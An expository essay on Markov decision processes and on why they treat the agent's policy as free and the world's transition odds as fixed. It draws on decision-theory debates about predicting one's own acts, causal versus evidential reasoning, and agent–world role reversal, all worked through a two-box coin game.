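# The asymmetry between agent and world in sequential decision models, and whether a world can be free

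## What a Markov decision process leaves open and what it fixes

Sequential decision-making means choosing actions one after another, where each choice brings some immediate payoff and changes the situation for the next choice. A shop that reorders stock every night faces such a problem, and so does a robot that must decide whether to keep working or recharge its battery. The standard mathematical model of these problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) traces the name to a 1957 book by the mathematician Richard Bellman, and the ideas to earlier work on statistical decisions, reservoir management and stochastic games, in which two or more decision-makers act on one system. Researchers use the model in operations research and in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards.

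A Markov decision process has an agent that acts and a world that responds. The agent may behave in any way, but the modeller fixes the world's behaviour in advance as a table of probabilities. This difference is easy to overlook when the world is a warehouse, but less so when it contains someone else who also makes choices.

### Agent, world and what passes between them

The agent is the part of the model that receives observations and selects actions. The world, which most of the literature calls the "environment", is everything that receives those actions and returns observations. Sutton and Barto describe this exchange as a series of steps in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent sees the world's state, a description of the situation it faces, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and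 picks again from a new state. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run.

The boundary between agent and world need not match the boundary of a body. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the world, including a robot's motors, a person's muscles, and whatever computes the reward. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may know a lot about what lies beyond it. It may even know exactly how its world works and still be unable to solve the problem, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

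A Markov decision process (MDP) is a list of five things, written $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$ in the notation of the University of Alberta course on reinforcement learning theory. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition probability $P_a(s,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each $s$ and $a$, these probabilities sum to 1 over all next states. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r_a(s)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on anything earlier. The modeller can meet this condition by including in the state whatever part of the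 past still matters.

*Decision Processes*, another textbook chapter, gives a small example. Each weekend Sam is either healthy or sick, and either relaxes or parties. If Sam is healthy, the chance of being healthy the next weekend is 0.95 after relaxing and 0.7 after partying. If Sam is sick, the chances are 0.5 and 0.1. Partying is always more fun at the time, worth 10 rather than 7 when Sam is healthy and 2 rather than 0 when Sam is sick. With a discount factor of 0.8, Sam does best to party when healthy and relax when sick, giving up 2 units of fun on a sick weekend for a better chance of healthy weekends later.

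That rule is a policy. A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation or history, where a history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. In an MDP the observations are the states themselves, so the history at step $t$ is $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)$, and a policy gives the probability $\pi_t(a \mid h_t)$ of each action after that history. Sam's rule depends only on the present state, but Sam could also follow a policy that depends on the number of weekends since the last illness, or on a coin toss.

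In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the world's state changes as before, but the agent does not see it. The agent receives signals that depend on the state and may be ambiguous or noisy, and it must choose based on its history of actions, signals and rewards. The formal definition adds a set of possible signals and the probability of each signal given the state. Sam is in a POMDP after waking up with a headache that might come from an illness or only from the party.

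The history-based version drops states. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) begins with a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is then any function from histories to probability distributions over actions, and a world is any function from histories that end in an action to probability distributions over observations. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that such definitions leave no real distinction between an agent and a policy. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that neither function is restricted, so the world may draw on the complete past, as the agent may. The two definitions have the same form, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into a world and vice versa.

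### A coin in one of two boxes

Each round, a hider puts a coin in one of two boxes, and the agent opens one. The agent earns 1 if the coin is there and 0 if not. Suppose the hider uses box 1 with probability 0.4 and box 2 with probability 0.6 each round, regardless of what happened before.

This game can be written as an MDP whose state is the result of the previous round, "found" or "missed", with an extra state for the start. From any of these states, opening box 1 leads to "found" with probability 0.4, and opening box 2 does so with probability 0.6. The game can also be written as a POMDP whose state is the coin's present location, which the agent learns only after opening a box. An MDP with the coin's location as its state would be a different game, because in an MDP the agent sees the state before it acts, so it would earn 1 every time.

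The value of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from following it, here counted per round:

| Policy | Expected reward per round |
|---|---|
| Always open box 1 | 0.4 |
| Always open box 2 | 0.6 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 |

More generally, an agent that opens box 1 with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $0.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.2q$. This is largest at $q = 0$, so the agent should open box 2 every time. Matching the hider's odds, with $q = 0.4$, gives only 0.52. Memory doesn't help, because after any history the agent still opens box 1 with some probability, and the same formula applies. Puterman and Chan prove the general result for one-period problems. Randomising over actions yields a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

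### The policy varies and the world stays put

Once there is a policy and a set of transition probabilities, every finite history has a definite probability. If $\mu(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state, the University of Alberta notes derive

$$\Pr(h_t) = \mu(s_0)\,\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}P_{a_i}(s_i, s_{i+1}).$$

The product has one factor for each move of the agent and one for each move of the world. If the agent chooses a box by tossing a fair coin, the chance that in a given round it opens box 2 and finds the coin hidden there is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Both kinds of factor enter the product in the same way.

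The imbalance comes in with the decision problem, which is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\!\left[\,\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_{A_t}(S_t)\right],$$

the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve under $P$. The policy $\pi$ stands beneath the "max", so it ranges over every rule the agent could follow. The transition probabilities $P$ appear only inside the expectation, and they are the same for every policy in the comparison. The policy is a variable and the world is a constant.

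In the coin game, the asymmetry between agent and world comes from how the problem is posed, not from the payoffs. If $p$ is the hider's probability of using box 1, the agent's expected reward is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, which doesn't change when $p$ and $q$ are exchanged. Only the instruction to maximise over $q$ while holding $p$ at 0.4 makes $q$ a choice and $p$ a fact.

Puterman and Chan list the planning horizon, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as the components of the model, and describe policies as "not part of the model definition". An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy, including those that randomise or depend on the whole history. The world has no such class of alternatives within the model, so changing the hider's 0.4 to 0.5 produces a different MDP.

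An agent that has to learn about the world still faces a constant, but does not know which one. Van Roy (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01*, calls an MDP a hypothesis about how the world's state evolves, and a hypothesis can be wrong. But the hider does not gain a second option because the agent does not know the number 0.4.

The asymmetry also remains without the Markov property. In the history-based version, the hider could remember the whole game and, for example, leave the coin in place until the agent finds it, then switch boxes. This function is more complex than a constant 0.4, but it is still a single function, and the agent still maximises against it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a world in this sense is not a joint probability distribution over actions and observations. It gives probabilities only for the observations,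 and a policy has to supply those for the actions. So even where the world may be as complicated as the agent, the policy is the part the model leaves open.

### Three things "free" may mean

Whether the agent in an MDP is free and its world is not depends on which of three meanings "free" has.

A quantity may be free because the model leaves it unset. The philosopher of physics Myrvold, in *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, describes the settings of experimental apparatus this way. A physicist works out what would follow from setting $a$ and from setting $b$, but does not use the theory to predict which one the experimenter will choose. Myrvold adds that whether a quantity is free depends on how it is treated, since one investigation may leave open a quantity that another derives from its laws. In a Markov decision process, the agent's policy is free in this sense, but the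 world's transition probabilities are not, because the modeller has already given them values. A hider's behaviour need not be fixed like this, though, and in a stochastic game the hider's policy is also left open.

A response may also be free because the past does not determine it. Van Roy shows that one can write the world's response as $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, W_{t+1})$, where $W_{t+1}$ is a random disturbance. In the coin game, suppose $W$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the hider uses box 1 whenever $W$ is below 0.4. Then the previous rounds and the agent's action do not determine where the coin is. In other MDPs, the current state and the action fully determine the response. In one of Van Roy's examples, a traveller on a map names the next point, then moves there if a road leads to it and stays put otherwise.

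How much this kind of freedom amounts to depends on what counts as the past. According to *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018), for any number of steps, every POMDP has an equivalent in which all the uncertainty is in the initial state and everything afterwards is deterministic. In ten rounds of the coin game, for example, the hider could draw up a list of ten box numbers before the first round, each of them a 1 with probability 0.4, and then follow the list. No policy would let an agent tell this hider from one who draws afresh every round. The past determines every move the hider makes if it includes the list, but not if it includes only the history that the agent has seen.

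Physicists had nearly the same argument about their own instruments in the 1970s, collected as Bell, Clauser and colleagues, *An Exchange on Local Beables*. John Bell called a variable free if its value gives no information about what went before, which is a stronger condition than being undetermined. He thought a deterministic machine could meet this condition well enough in practice if its output depended on something like the millionth digit of an input. Abner Shimony replied that strictly speaking it could not, because a complete description of the machine's inner state would rule out one of the outputs. The same objection can be made to the hider's list.

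The most demanding meaning is behaviour that no probability law describes. Irregular behaviour can still follow such a law. In an example adapted from an exercise by Puterman and Chan, a hider puts a coin in box 1 for one round, box 2 for three, box 1 for nine, box 2 for twenty-seven, and so on. The share of rounds with the coin in box 1 keeps swinging between about a quarter and about three quarters, so it never settles on a long-run frequency. Yet a law that gives probability 1 to the scheduled box in each round describes this hider perfectly. For a hider to be lawless, every assignment of odds would have to be wrong, including odds that change from round to round and depend on the whole history, and it is not obvious what that would be like.

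A standard MDP cannot represent such a world, because its definition requires probabilities for what follows each state and action. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) remarks that a world's inner workings can be arbitrarily complex and the designer can still think of it as sampling the next observation, given the history and the action. This modelling choice assumes from the start that the world is not lawless.

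Each policy in the maximisation is also lawful, in that it sets the odds of the agent's actions. An agent that tosses a coin is undetermined from round to round, but so is the hider. The model assigns no odds to the choice among policies.

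## Why the model gives odds for the world's moves but not for the agent's

A randomised policy is only an apparent exception, because its probabilities belong to a device the agent has picked. If the agent opens box 1 with probability 0.4, the model does contain a number for what the agent will do, but that number is the chance that the device, such as a spinner with two fifths of its face marked "1", selects box 1.

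Once the agent has handed its choice to the spinner, 0.4 is a good forecast of where the spinner will stop. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek describes a diner who lets a fair coin decide between red and white wine and so ought to give each wine a probability of one half. But that forecast is about the coin, and it comes after the decision to toss it. The model gives no odds for the choice of policy, or for the act itself when the agent doesn't randomise. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this is just a feature of some models or whether a deciding agent cannot sensibly have odds for its own choice.

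### Two ways to write down an act

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) traces decision theory's two main ways of representing an act to Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. For Savage, an act is a function from states of nature to outcomes. Opening box 1 is the function that gives 1 if the coin is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2. To value this act, the agent needs only the odds for the coin's location. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so the agent can give "I open box 1" a probability just as it can "the coin is in box 1".

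A Markov decision process follows Savage. The action appears as a subscript in $P_a(s,s')$, so each action has its own table of odds, and the model assigns no weights to the tables. We can treat these odds as conditional on the action without giving the action a probability if we take conditional probabilities as basic, rather than using the textbook definition of the probability of $B$ given $A$ as $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(A)$, which requires $P(A)$ to exist. Liu and Price (2019) point out in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Frank Ramsey already took conditional probabilities as basic in the 1920s. Hájek prefers this too, although he thinks agents may have odds for their own acts.

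Spohn (1977) made the omission a principle, holding that an adequate decision model should contain no probabilities for acts. Isaac Levi later summed up the idea in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates two versions. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Most defenders apply both theses only to the agent's current choice, so the agent may still predict what it will do tomorrow, and an onlooker may predict what it will do now.

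### Betting on one's own act

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that an agent's bets measure its probabilities. Suppose an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for 45 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. Its probability for rain is then 0.45, the price divided by the stake. This ratio is the agent's betting rate, and it should not depend on the size of the stake.

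Suppose the agent in the coin game can buy a bet that it will open box 1, with payment in the same units as the reward. Without the bet, opening box 1 is worth 0.4 and opening box 2 is worth 0.6. A bet with a stake of 0.75 and a price of 0.5 brings a net gain of 0.25 if the agent wins. This raises the value of opening box 1 to 0.65, so the agent should buy the bet and open box 1. If the stake is 0.3 and the price is 0.2, the gain is only 0.1, so the agent should decline and open box 2. The ratio of price to stake is two thirds in both cases, yet the agent accepts one bet and refuses the other. Spohn concluded that the agent has no betting rate for its own act, and so no probability for it.

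Levi's version, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), treats the bet and the act as one choice. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the agent opens box 2, and costs $C$. The agent now has four options:

| | Opens box 1 | Opens box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the bet | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Buys the bet | 0.4 − C | 0.6 + 1 − C |

At any price below 1, the agent's best option is to buy the bet and open box 2, and at a price of 1 this is still as good as any other option. The agent's betting rate for opening box 2 is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will open box 2.

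Levi adds the weak thesis that an act is not an option for an agent who is certain it won't perform it. Box 1 is then no longer an option, so the rule "choose the act with the highest expected reward" excludes nothing. The same happens in every choice. To keep the rule from being empty, Levi denies that the agent has probabilities for its options while it deliberates.

### How far the replies go

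Rabinowicz objects that an agent willing to buy the bet and open box 2 together need not be willing to buy the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow car may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if unsure of swerving. Similarly, an agent that is not quite sure of opening box 2 should not pay 1 for a bet that returns at most 1. Levi answers that this doubt cannot arise, because he has stipulated that the agent controls the bet and the act together. A bet "on its own" would require the agent to be forecasting rather than deciding. Levi's answer seems right about the case he describes, but it makes the betting rate of 1 a result of the agent's control, so it is unclear why that rate should measure a belief.

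Hájek and Rabinowicz both argue against the link between bets and beliefs. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure, but he could still have had an opinion before anyone offered it. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no betting rates for its current options, and concludes that probabilities need not correspond to betting rates.

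Rabinowicz even describes an arrangement that would measure such a probability. The agent agrees to a price $C$ for a bet that pays 1 if it performs the act, without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell the bet. If its probability for the act is $p$, buying is worth $p - C$ and selling is worth $C - p$. One of these is negative unless $C = p$, so an agent that guards against the worse case accepts only that price. Since it doesn't know which side it will be on, the agreement gives it no new reason to act either way. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare in practice.

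These replies show that the betting argument does not prove that probabilities for one's own acts are incoherent. By 2007, Levi does not claim that they are. He writes that an agent could assign them, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". This is close to another of Spohn's arguments, that an agent takes the act it likes best, however probable that act is.

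Rabinowicz and Hájek both find uses for the probabilities an agent gives its own acts. An agent can save effort by spending less thought on options it will probably reject. In some theories, such as Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, the agent repeatedly raises its probability for whichever acts look better than its present mixture of acts. The probabilities can settle or keep moving. In the story "Death in Damascus", a person's growing inclination to go to one city is evidence that Death is waiting there, which makes the other city more attractive, so the person's inclination moves back and forth between them.

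That last use depends on a link between the person's choice and where Death is. The coin game with fixed odds has no such link. The coin is in box 1 with probability 0.4 whether the agent expects to open that box with probability 0.1 or 0.9. Spohn's argument therefore works for an MDP, where an action's value in a given state does not depend on how likely the agent was to take it, but not for every decision problem.

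James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, holds that agents do have beliefs about their own decisions and need them. In his model, as Liu and Price describe it, an agent's confidence that it will decide on an act rises or falls during deliberation with how good the act looks. This would be wishful thinking about most subjects, but a belief about one's own decision can make itself true, so it supplies its own evidence. Joyce still agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and he keeps an act's probability out of the calculation of its value. Liu and Price conclude that he and the defenders of the thesis differ mostly over words, since Ramsey would have called Joyce's "belief" an intention.

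Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, criticizes the weak thesis with the example of someone who is told by a trusted friend that she will adopt a child. She believes the friend but hasn't decided, because she hasn't yet seen the reasons the way the friend expects her to. She doesn't need to set the forecast aside while she decides. Hieronymi separates being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. The adoption is certain but still depends on her decision, while a person with a genetic condition may face a 30% chance of illness that nothing they do will change.

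An agent in the coin game can likewise be sure that it will open box 2, since 0.6 is more than 0.4, and still open it because it chose to. If Hieronymi is right, Levi has no reason to remove box 1 from the agent's options. The model would then omit the odds of the agent's act because the maximisation doesn't need them, not because a free agent has to be unpredictable to itself.

*Deliberation and Prediction (2016)* argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, and treats the debate as being about whether someone who is deciding can rationally take account of evidence about what they are likely to do. A related question is what the act itself is evidence of, and an agent that gets this wrong can lose its reward.

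### Acting is not observing

Seeing someone carry an umbrella is evidence of rain, but picking up an umbrella oneself does not make rain more likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built this difference into the mathematics of cause and effect. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, apply his method to a single decision. There is a hidden state $s$, an act $a$ and an observation $e$. The state may influence both the act and the observation, and the act influences the observation. The joint probability is

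$$P(s,a,e) = P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(e \mid s,a).$$

When someone sets the act from outside, whatever used to produce it no longer matters. Pearl writes this as $\mathrm{do}(a)$ and deletes the factor for the act:

$$P(s,e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a).$$

The state keeps its original probability $P(s)$. If the agent merely observed $a$, it would use Bayes' rule to replace $P(s)$ with $P(s \mid a)$.

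The difference matters when an agent learns by watching someone else. Pedro Ortega and colleagues describe the danger in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). Suppose that a demonstrator always knows which box holds the coin and always opens it. After watching many rounds, the agent has learned, correctly, that the coin is in whichever box the demonstrator opens. Now the agent plays alone. It doesn't know where the coin is and gives each box a probability of 0.5. It settles on box 1 and, before looking inside, updates on its own act as if the demonstrator had made it:

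$$P(s{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

The agent is now certain that the coin is in box 1, although it has learned nothing. If it could place a side bet before looking inside, it would bet everything on box 1, which has only an even chance of holding the coin. Treating the act as an intervention gives $P(s{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = 0.5$, which is correct.

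The probability of a history in an MDP is a product of policy factors and world factors. Suppose the agent wonders whether the hider uses box 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.7. To compare the two hypotheses, it divides the probability of the history under one by its probability under the other. The agent's own policy depends only on the history, so its policy factors are the same under both hypotheses and cancel. Only the world's factors remain, and the agent learns from where the coin turned up. The demonstrator's policy depends on the coin's hidden location, so those factors don't cancel, and watching the demonstrator open box 1 is informative. The deluded agent mistakenly uses the demonstrator's factors for its own acts.

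The general principle, which Joyce calls evidential autonomy, is that a rational agent may, while deliberating, ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. In support, Joyce cites Pearl's remark, reproduced by Liu and Price, that actions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey". When an agent starts to choose for itself, it breaks the pattern set by its own or someone else's past behaviour.

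Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should always ignore the evidence that its own act provides. Causal decision theory values an act using $P(s)$, and evidential decision theory uses $P(s \mid a)$. Everitt and colleagues give a standard example for each side. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. Under causal decision theory, it should take both, because the contents can no longer change. In the second example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but under evidential decision theory the agent should avoid it because it would be a sign of infection.

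The demonstrator case is a plainer mistake than either of these. The agent's choice of box 1 did not come from knowledge of where the coin was, so even an evidential decision theorist should reject the probabilities the agent used. The dispute between the two rules is about cases where the hidden state is linked to the agent's own choice.

### Three accounts of the agent's standpoint

Deleting the factor for the act treats the act as if it had no earlier causes. Real agents are made of the same stuff as the rest of the world, so this exception needs explaining. Decision theory does not require agents to escape the laws of nature. Schwarz contrasts someone who falls out of a helicopter, who will hit the ground whatever they want, with a hiker at a junction, who turns left or right depending on what they believe and want. The hiker can have this kind of control even if their beliefs and wants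 have a full causal explanation.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli attributes the agent's exemption to the way a system is described. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he defines an agent as a system whose physical links an account neglects. A gas warms when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives a mass of air down a mountainside. Someone studying the gas can treat both the person and the wind as agents by starting with the compression and not asking what caused it. A more complete account could trace the causes of the push or the wind.

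Rovelli also distinguishes kinds of agents. A meteorite hitting the Moon is an external agent, which means we disregard what caused it to hit. A human being is an independent agent, whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. He sets aside "supernatural" agents, which would follow neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws, because they contradict what we know about the world. On his account, the hider could also be the agent. An author who wanted to know how box-openers respond to different hiding places could start with the hider's move and leave out its causes.

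Jessica Taylor instead takes choice as basic. An agent observes, thinks and acts, and physical laws are its conjectures about what will happen, which it can test by acting. For example, the agent can refute "If I strike this match, it will light" by striking the match and seeing that it doesn't light. "I will open box 2" cannot be a law for the agent in the same way, because the agent can refute it at will by opening box 1. The same is true of "I will do whatever this formula gives", as long as the agent can work out the formula's result first and then do something else.

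This excludes only laws that the agent can apply to itself in time, so it doesn't disprove determinism. Taylor considers an agent that runs on a computer and knows the computer's program. To find out what the computer does at step 1,000, the agent has to run the program for 1,000 steps, and by then it has already acted. The agent's choice never conflicts with the computer's determined output. A determinist can fairly reply that the agent's inability to predict its act is a limit on knowledge, and that the act may have been settled all along. Taylor's order of explanation doesn't refute this reply, but it explains why the agent can't use it when choosing a box.

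The philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that an agent can't treat its future as a settled object of knowledge, because any forecast of its own act can become a reason to overturn it. In *The Open Universe*, she imagines asking a computer that knows every physical fact whether the word about to appear on its screen is "no". Any answer it gives is false because answering changes what appears on the screen, although any other computer could answer correctly. A person who uses beliefs to guide action is in a similar position. Someone might agonise all night and settle on the cautious option, then hear their partner say "I knew you'd do that" and angrily do the opposite.

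Ismael is describing what an agent could do with a forecast. An agent that wants the coin and hears that it will open box 2 has no reason to do otherwise, as in Hieronymi's adoption example. Ismael allows for this, since interference can also make a prediction come true. Her argument supports the claim that the agent can always prove a forecast of its own act wrong, but not the stronger claim that no such forecast can be stable.

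The accounts differ on what a world needs to count as an agent. Rovelli's notion of an agent includes the wind, so any world can be an agent if someone starts the description there. Ismael's kind of interference requires a system that represents what it is about to do, as a hider may but a random number generator does not. Taylor's account requires a chooser that can test conjectures. The free will theorem in quantum mechanics raises the separate question of whether a physical thing with no point of view, such as a particle, could be free.

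### Putting the agent inside the world

An MDP is what Everitt and colleagues call a dualistic model. The agent affects the world only through its actions, and the world has no other information about the agent. This is accurate for a program playing chess. It is not accurate for an agent whose program other people can read, or for a robot that has to repair its own hardware. For such cases they propose a physicalistic model, in which the world contains the agent. A hidden state $s$ may hold facts about the agent that the agent itself doesn't know. If $h_i$ is the history before step $i$, the probability of the state together with the actions and observations up to step $t$ is

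$$\mu(s, h_{t+1}) = \mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)\,\mu(e_i \mid s, h_i, a_i).$$

The agent's actions now have odds, in the factor $\mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)$. Everitt and colleagues require all of these odds to be above zero, because an agent can't work out what would follow from an action by conditioning on it if the action has probability zero. They note that this is awkward, because the agent's actual policy is deterministic but its model of itself always leaves some uncertainty about what it will do.

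A version of the coin game shows the effect these odds can have. Suppose a factory builds agents with one of two kinds of wiring, and the agents can't inspect their own. One agent in five has wiring that makes it open box 1 with probability 0.99, and the rest have wiring that makes this probability 0.01. The hider sees the wiring and puts the coin in box 1 with probability 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The overall probability that the coin is in box 1 is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, as before.

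| | Value of opening box 1 | Value of opening box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Evidential rule | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The causal rule deletes the odds for the agent's act, keeps the probability of the first kind of wiring at one in five, and recommends box 2. Under the evidential rule, opening box 1 is strong evidence of the first kind of wiring. The hider favours box 1 under that wiring, so the rule recommends box 1. In the original game, where the hider knows nothing about the agent, the two rules always give the same recommendation. An MDP has a single transition table, which doesn't show which rule was used. Everitt and colleagues observe that Savage's form can be recovered from either rule, using $P(\cdot \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ as the odds for each action under the causal rule and $P(\cdot \mid a)$ under the evidential rule.

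When the agent acts over several rounds, the evidential rule splits again, into one version that treats only the agent's next action as evidence about the hidden state and another that treats its whole policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find just one natural extension of the causal rule, because intervening on either the action or the policy provides no evidence about that state.

Putting the agent inside the world therefore removes one half of the asymmetry. $\mu$ gives odds for both the agent and the hider, and an onlooker could use the same formula to forecast either of them. But when the agent decides, it still compares its own possible policies and takes the best, while holding the hider's response to each kind of wiring fixed. Even an agent that predicts its own actions as part of the universe must still choose one. In the factory example, the agent has to choose a box even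 though it already forecasts that it will open box 1 with probability $0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.206$.

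## What happens when agent and world exchange roles

If we have odds for both the box-opener and the hider, either can be the agent under the history-based definitions of Abel and colleagues, because swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns one into the other. In the coin game, the hider's placements become the actions and the opened boxes become the observations. The hider is then an agent with a simple policy, using box 1 with probability 0.4, and the person opening boxes is the world it acts on.

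If the agent starts each round, the world replies to the action the agent has just taken, while the agent replies only to observations from earlier rounds. A hider who moves second could cheat by waiting until the agent points to a box and then putting the coin in the other one. An honest hider's function ignores the latest action. Abel and colleagues address this apparent obstacle to exchanging roles by allowing histories to begin with either kind of symbol, so that either side can start. They let the agent go first "purely for convenience".

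One method can also model both the agent and the world. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) group two histories together if they give the same odds for future observations under every sequence of future actions. Each group is one state of a minimal model of the world. Exchanging actions and observations gives a minimal model of the agent. In the coin game, the model of a hider with fixed odds has one state, because past rounds don't change those odds. The model of an opener who always tries the box where the coin last was has two. Baltieri and colleagues also define a joint model, which predicts actions and observations together and has no boundary between agent and world.

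### The agent as a physicist's environment

Physicists who study cause and effect sometimes describe an experimenter as a laboratory inside an environment. Something enters the laboratory, the experimenter acts on it, and something leaves. The environment is a function that may use what leaves the laboratory to set what enters it. Physicists allow this loop because they use such functions to study spacetimes in which a path can lead back into its own past. To exclude paradoxes, they require exactly one consistent outcome for each thing the laboratory might do. A function that meets this requirement is called a process function.

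Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, proved that deterministic agents with memory correspond one to one with process functions of this kind. Wilson's agent starts a round with a memory $m$ and takes the action $\pi(m)$. The world, a POMDP without randomness, returns an observation $o$, and the agent updates its memory to $U(m, \pi(m), o)$. A single function describes the agent's whole part in the round:

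$$w(m,o) = \big(U(m,\pi(m),o),\; \pi(m)\big).$$

It takes a memory and an observation, and gives a new memory and an action. For a general function of this type, nothing yet prevents the action from depending on an observation that arrives after it. The physicists' requirement prevents it. Write $w^A$ for the part of $w$ that gives the action, and let $g$ be any rule a world might use to turn actions into observations. For every $m$ and every $g$, the equation

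$$o = g\big(w^A(m,o)\big)$$

must have exactly one solution.

Suppose an opener could always open the box that holds the coin this round, without looking first. If the hider always puts the coin in the box the opener opens, it is consistent for both to use box 1 or for both to use box 2, and nothing determines which occurs. If the hider always uses the other box, no outcome is consistent.

Wilson's proof generalises the case with two solutions. If two observations led to different actions from the same memory, some world would return, for each of those actions, the observation that leads to it, and the equation would have two solutions. So in a process function the action can depend only on the memory. It is then easy to read a policy and a memory update off $w$. The recovered update may differ from the original for actions that the agent never takes, so in the theorem two agents are the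 same if they behave alike in every deterministic POMDP.

The mathematical object $w$ has opposite roles in physics and decision theory. It is the environment in physics, where the function inserted into it is the laboratory, and the agent in decision theory, where the inserted function is the world.

But the theorem does not make agent and world interchangeable within a round. The world can be any function, while the agent has to satisfy the condition on solutions. This difference comes from where the round begins. If a round ran from an observation to the next action, the world would move first and the condition would apply to it instead. The theorem also covers only deterministic agents, so it excludes those that choose actions at random.

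For teams, the condition no longer guarantees an order. In a game Wilson describes, three players in a circle each see one bit and answer with one bit, and they can't communicate between rounds. If at least two of the bits are 0, each player must repeat the previous player's bit. Otherwise, each must give the opposite of the next player's bit. If someone has to answer first, knowing only their own bit, the team wins at most three quarters of the time. The team would always win if each player answered 1 exactly when the previous player's bit is 1 and the next player's is 0. This rule is a process function, so it never leads to a contradiction, but no team whose members act in some order could follow it, because each answer depends on what the other players see in the same round.

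### A table of options without odds

The coin game can also do without histories and probabilities. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the world, and a function that gives an outcome for each pair. They call this a Cartesian frame. A finite one is just a table:

| | Coin in box 1 | Coin in box 2 |
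|---|---|---|
| Open box 1 | found | missed |
| Open box 2 | missed | found |

The table contains no rewards or forecasts of what either side will do. Swapping its rows and columns exchanges agent and world. Here the resulting table has the same entries as the original. The hider's two places are options in exactly the same sense as the agent's two boxes.

Other tables change when we transpose them. If the agent can look before it chooses, it has four options: always open box 1, always open box 2, open the box with the coin, or open the empty box. In the transposed table, the hider has two options and faces four kinds of opener, so exchanging the roles does not make the two sides equally powerful.

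*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses such tables to define what an agent can control and observe. An agent controls a fact if it has one option that guarantees the fact is true and another that guarantees it is false, whatever the world does. The agent that looks first controls whether it finds the coin. The ordinary agent doesn't control this, and neither does the hider in either table. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that follows the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. If the table records the coin's location as well as the result, the agent that looks first can observe the location in this sense.

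No agent can observe what it controls. Suppose the agent that looks first could also observe whether it was about to find the coin. It could then do the opposite of what it observed. This is the same kind of contradiction as in the case where the hider and opener have no consistent outcome.

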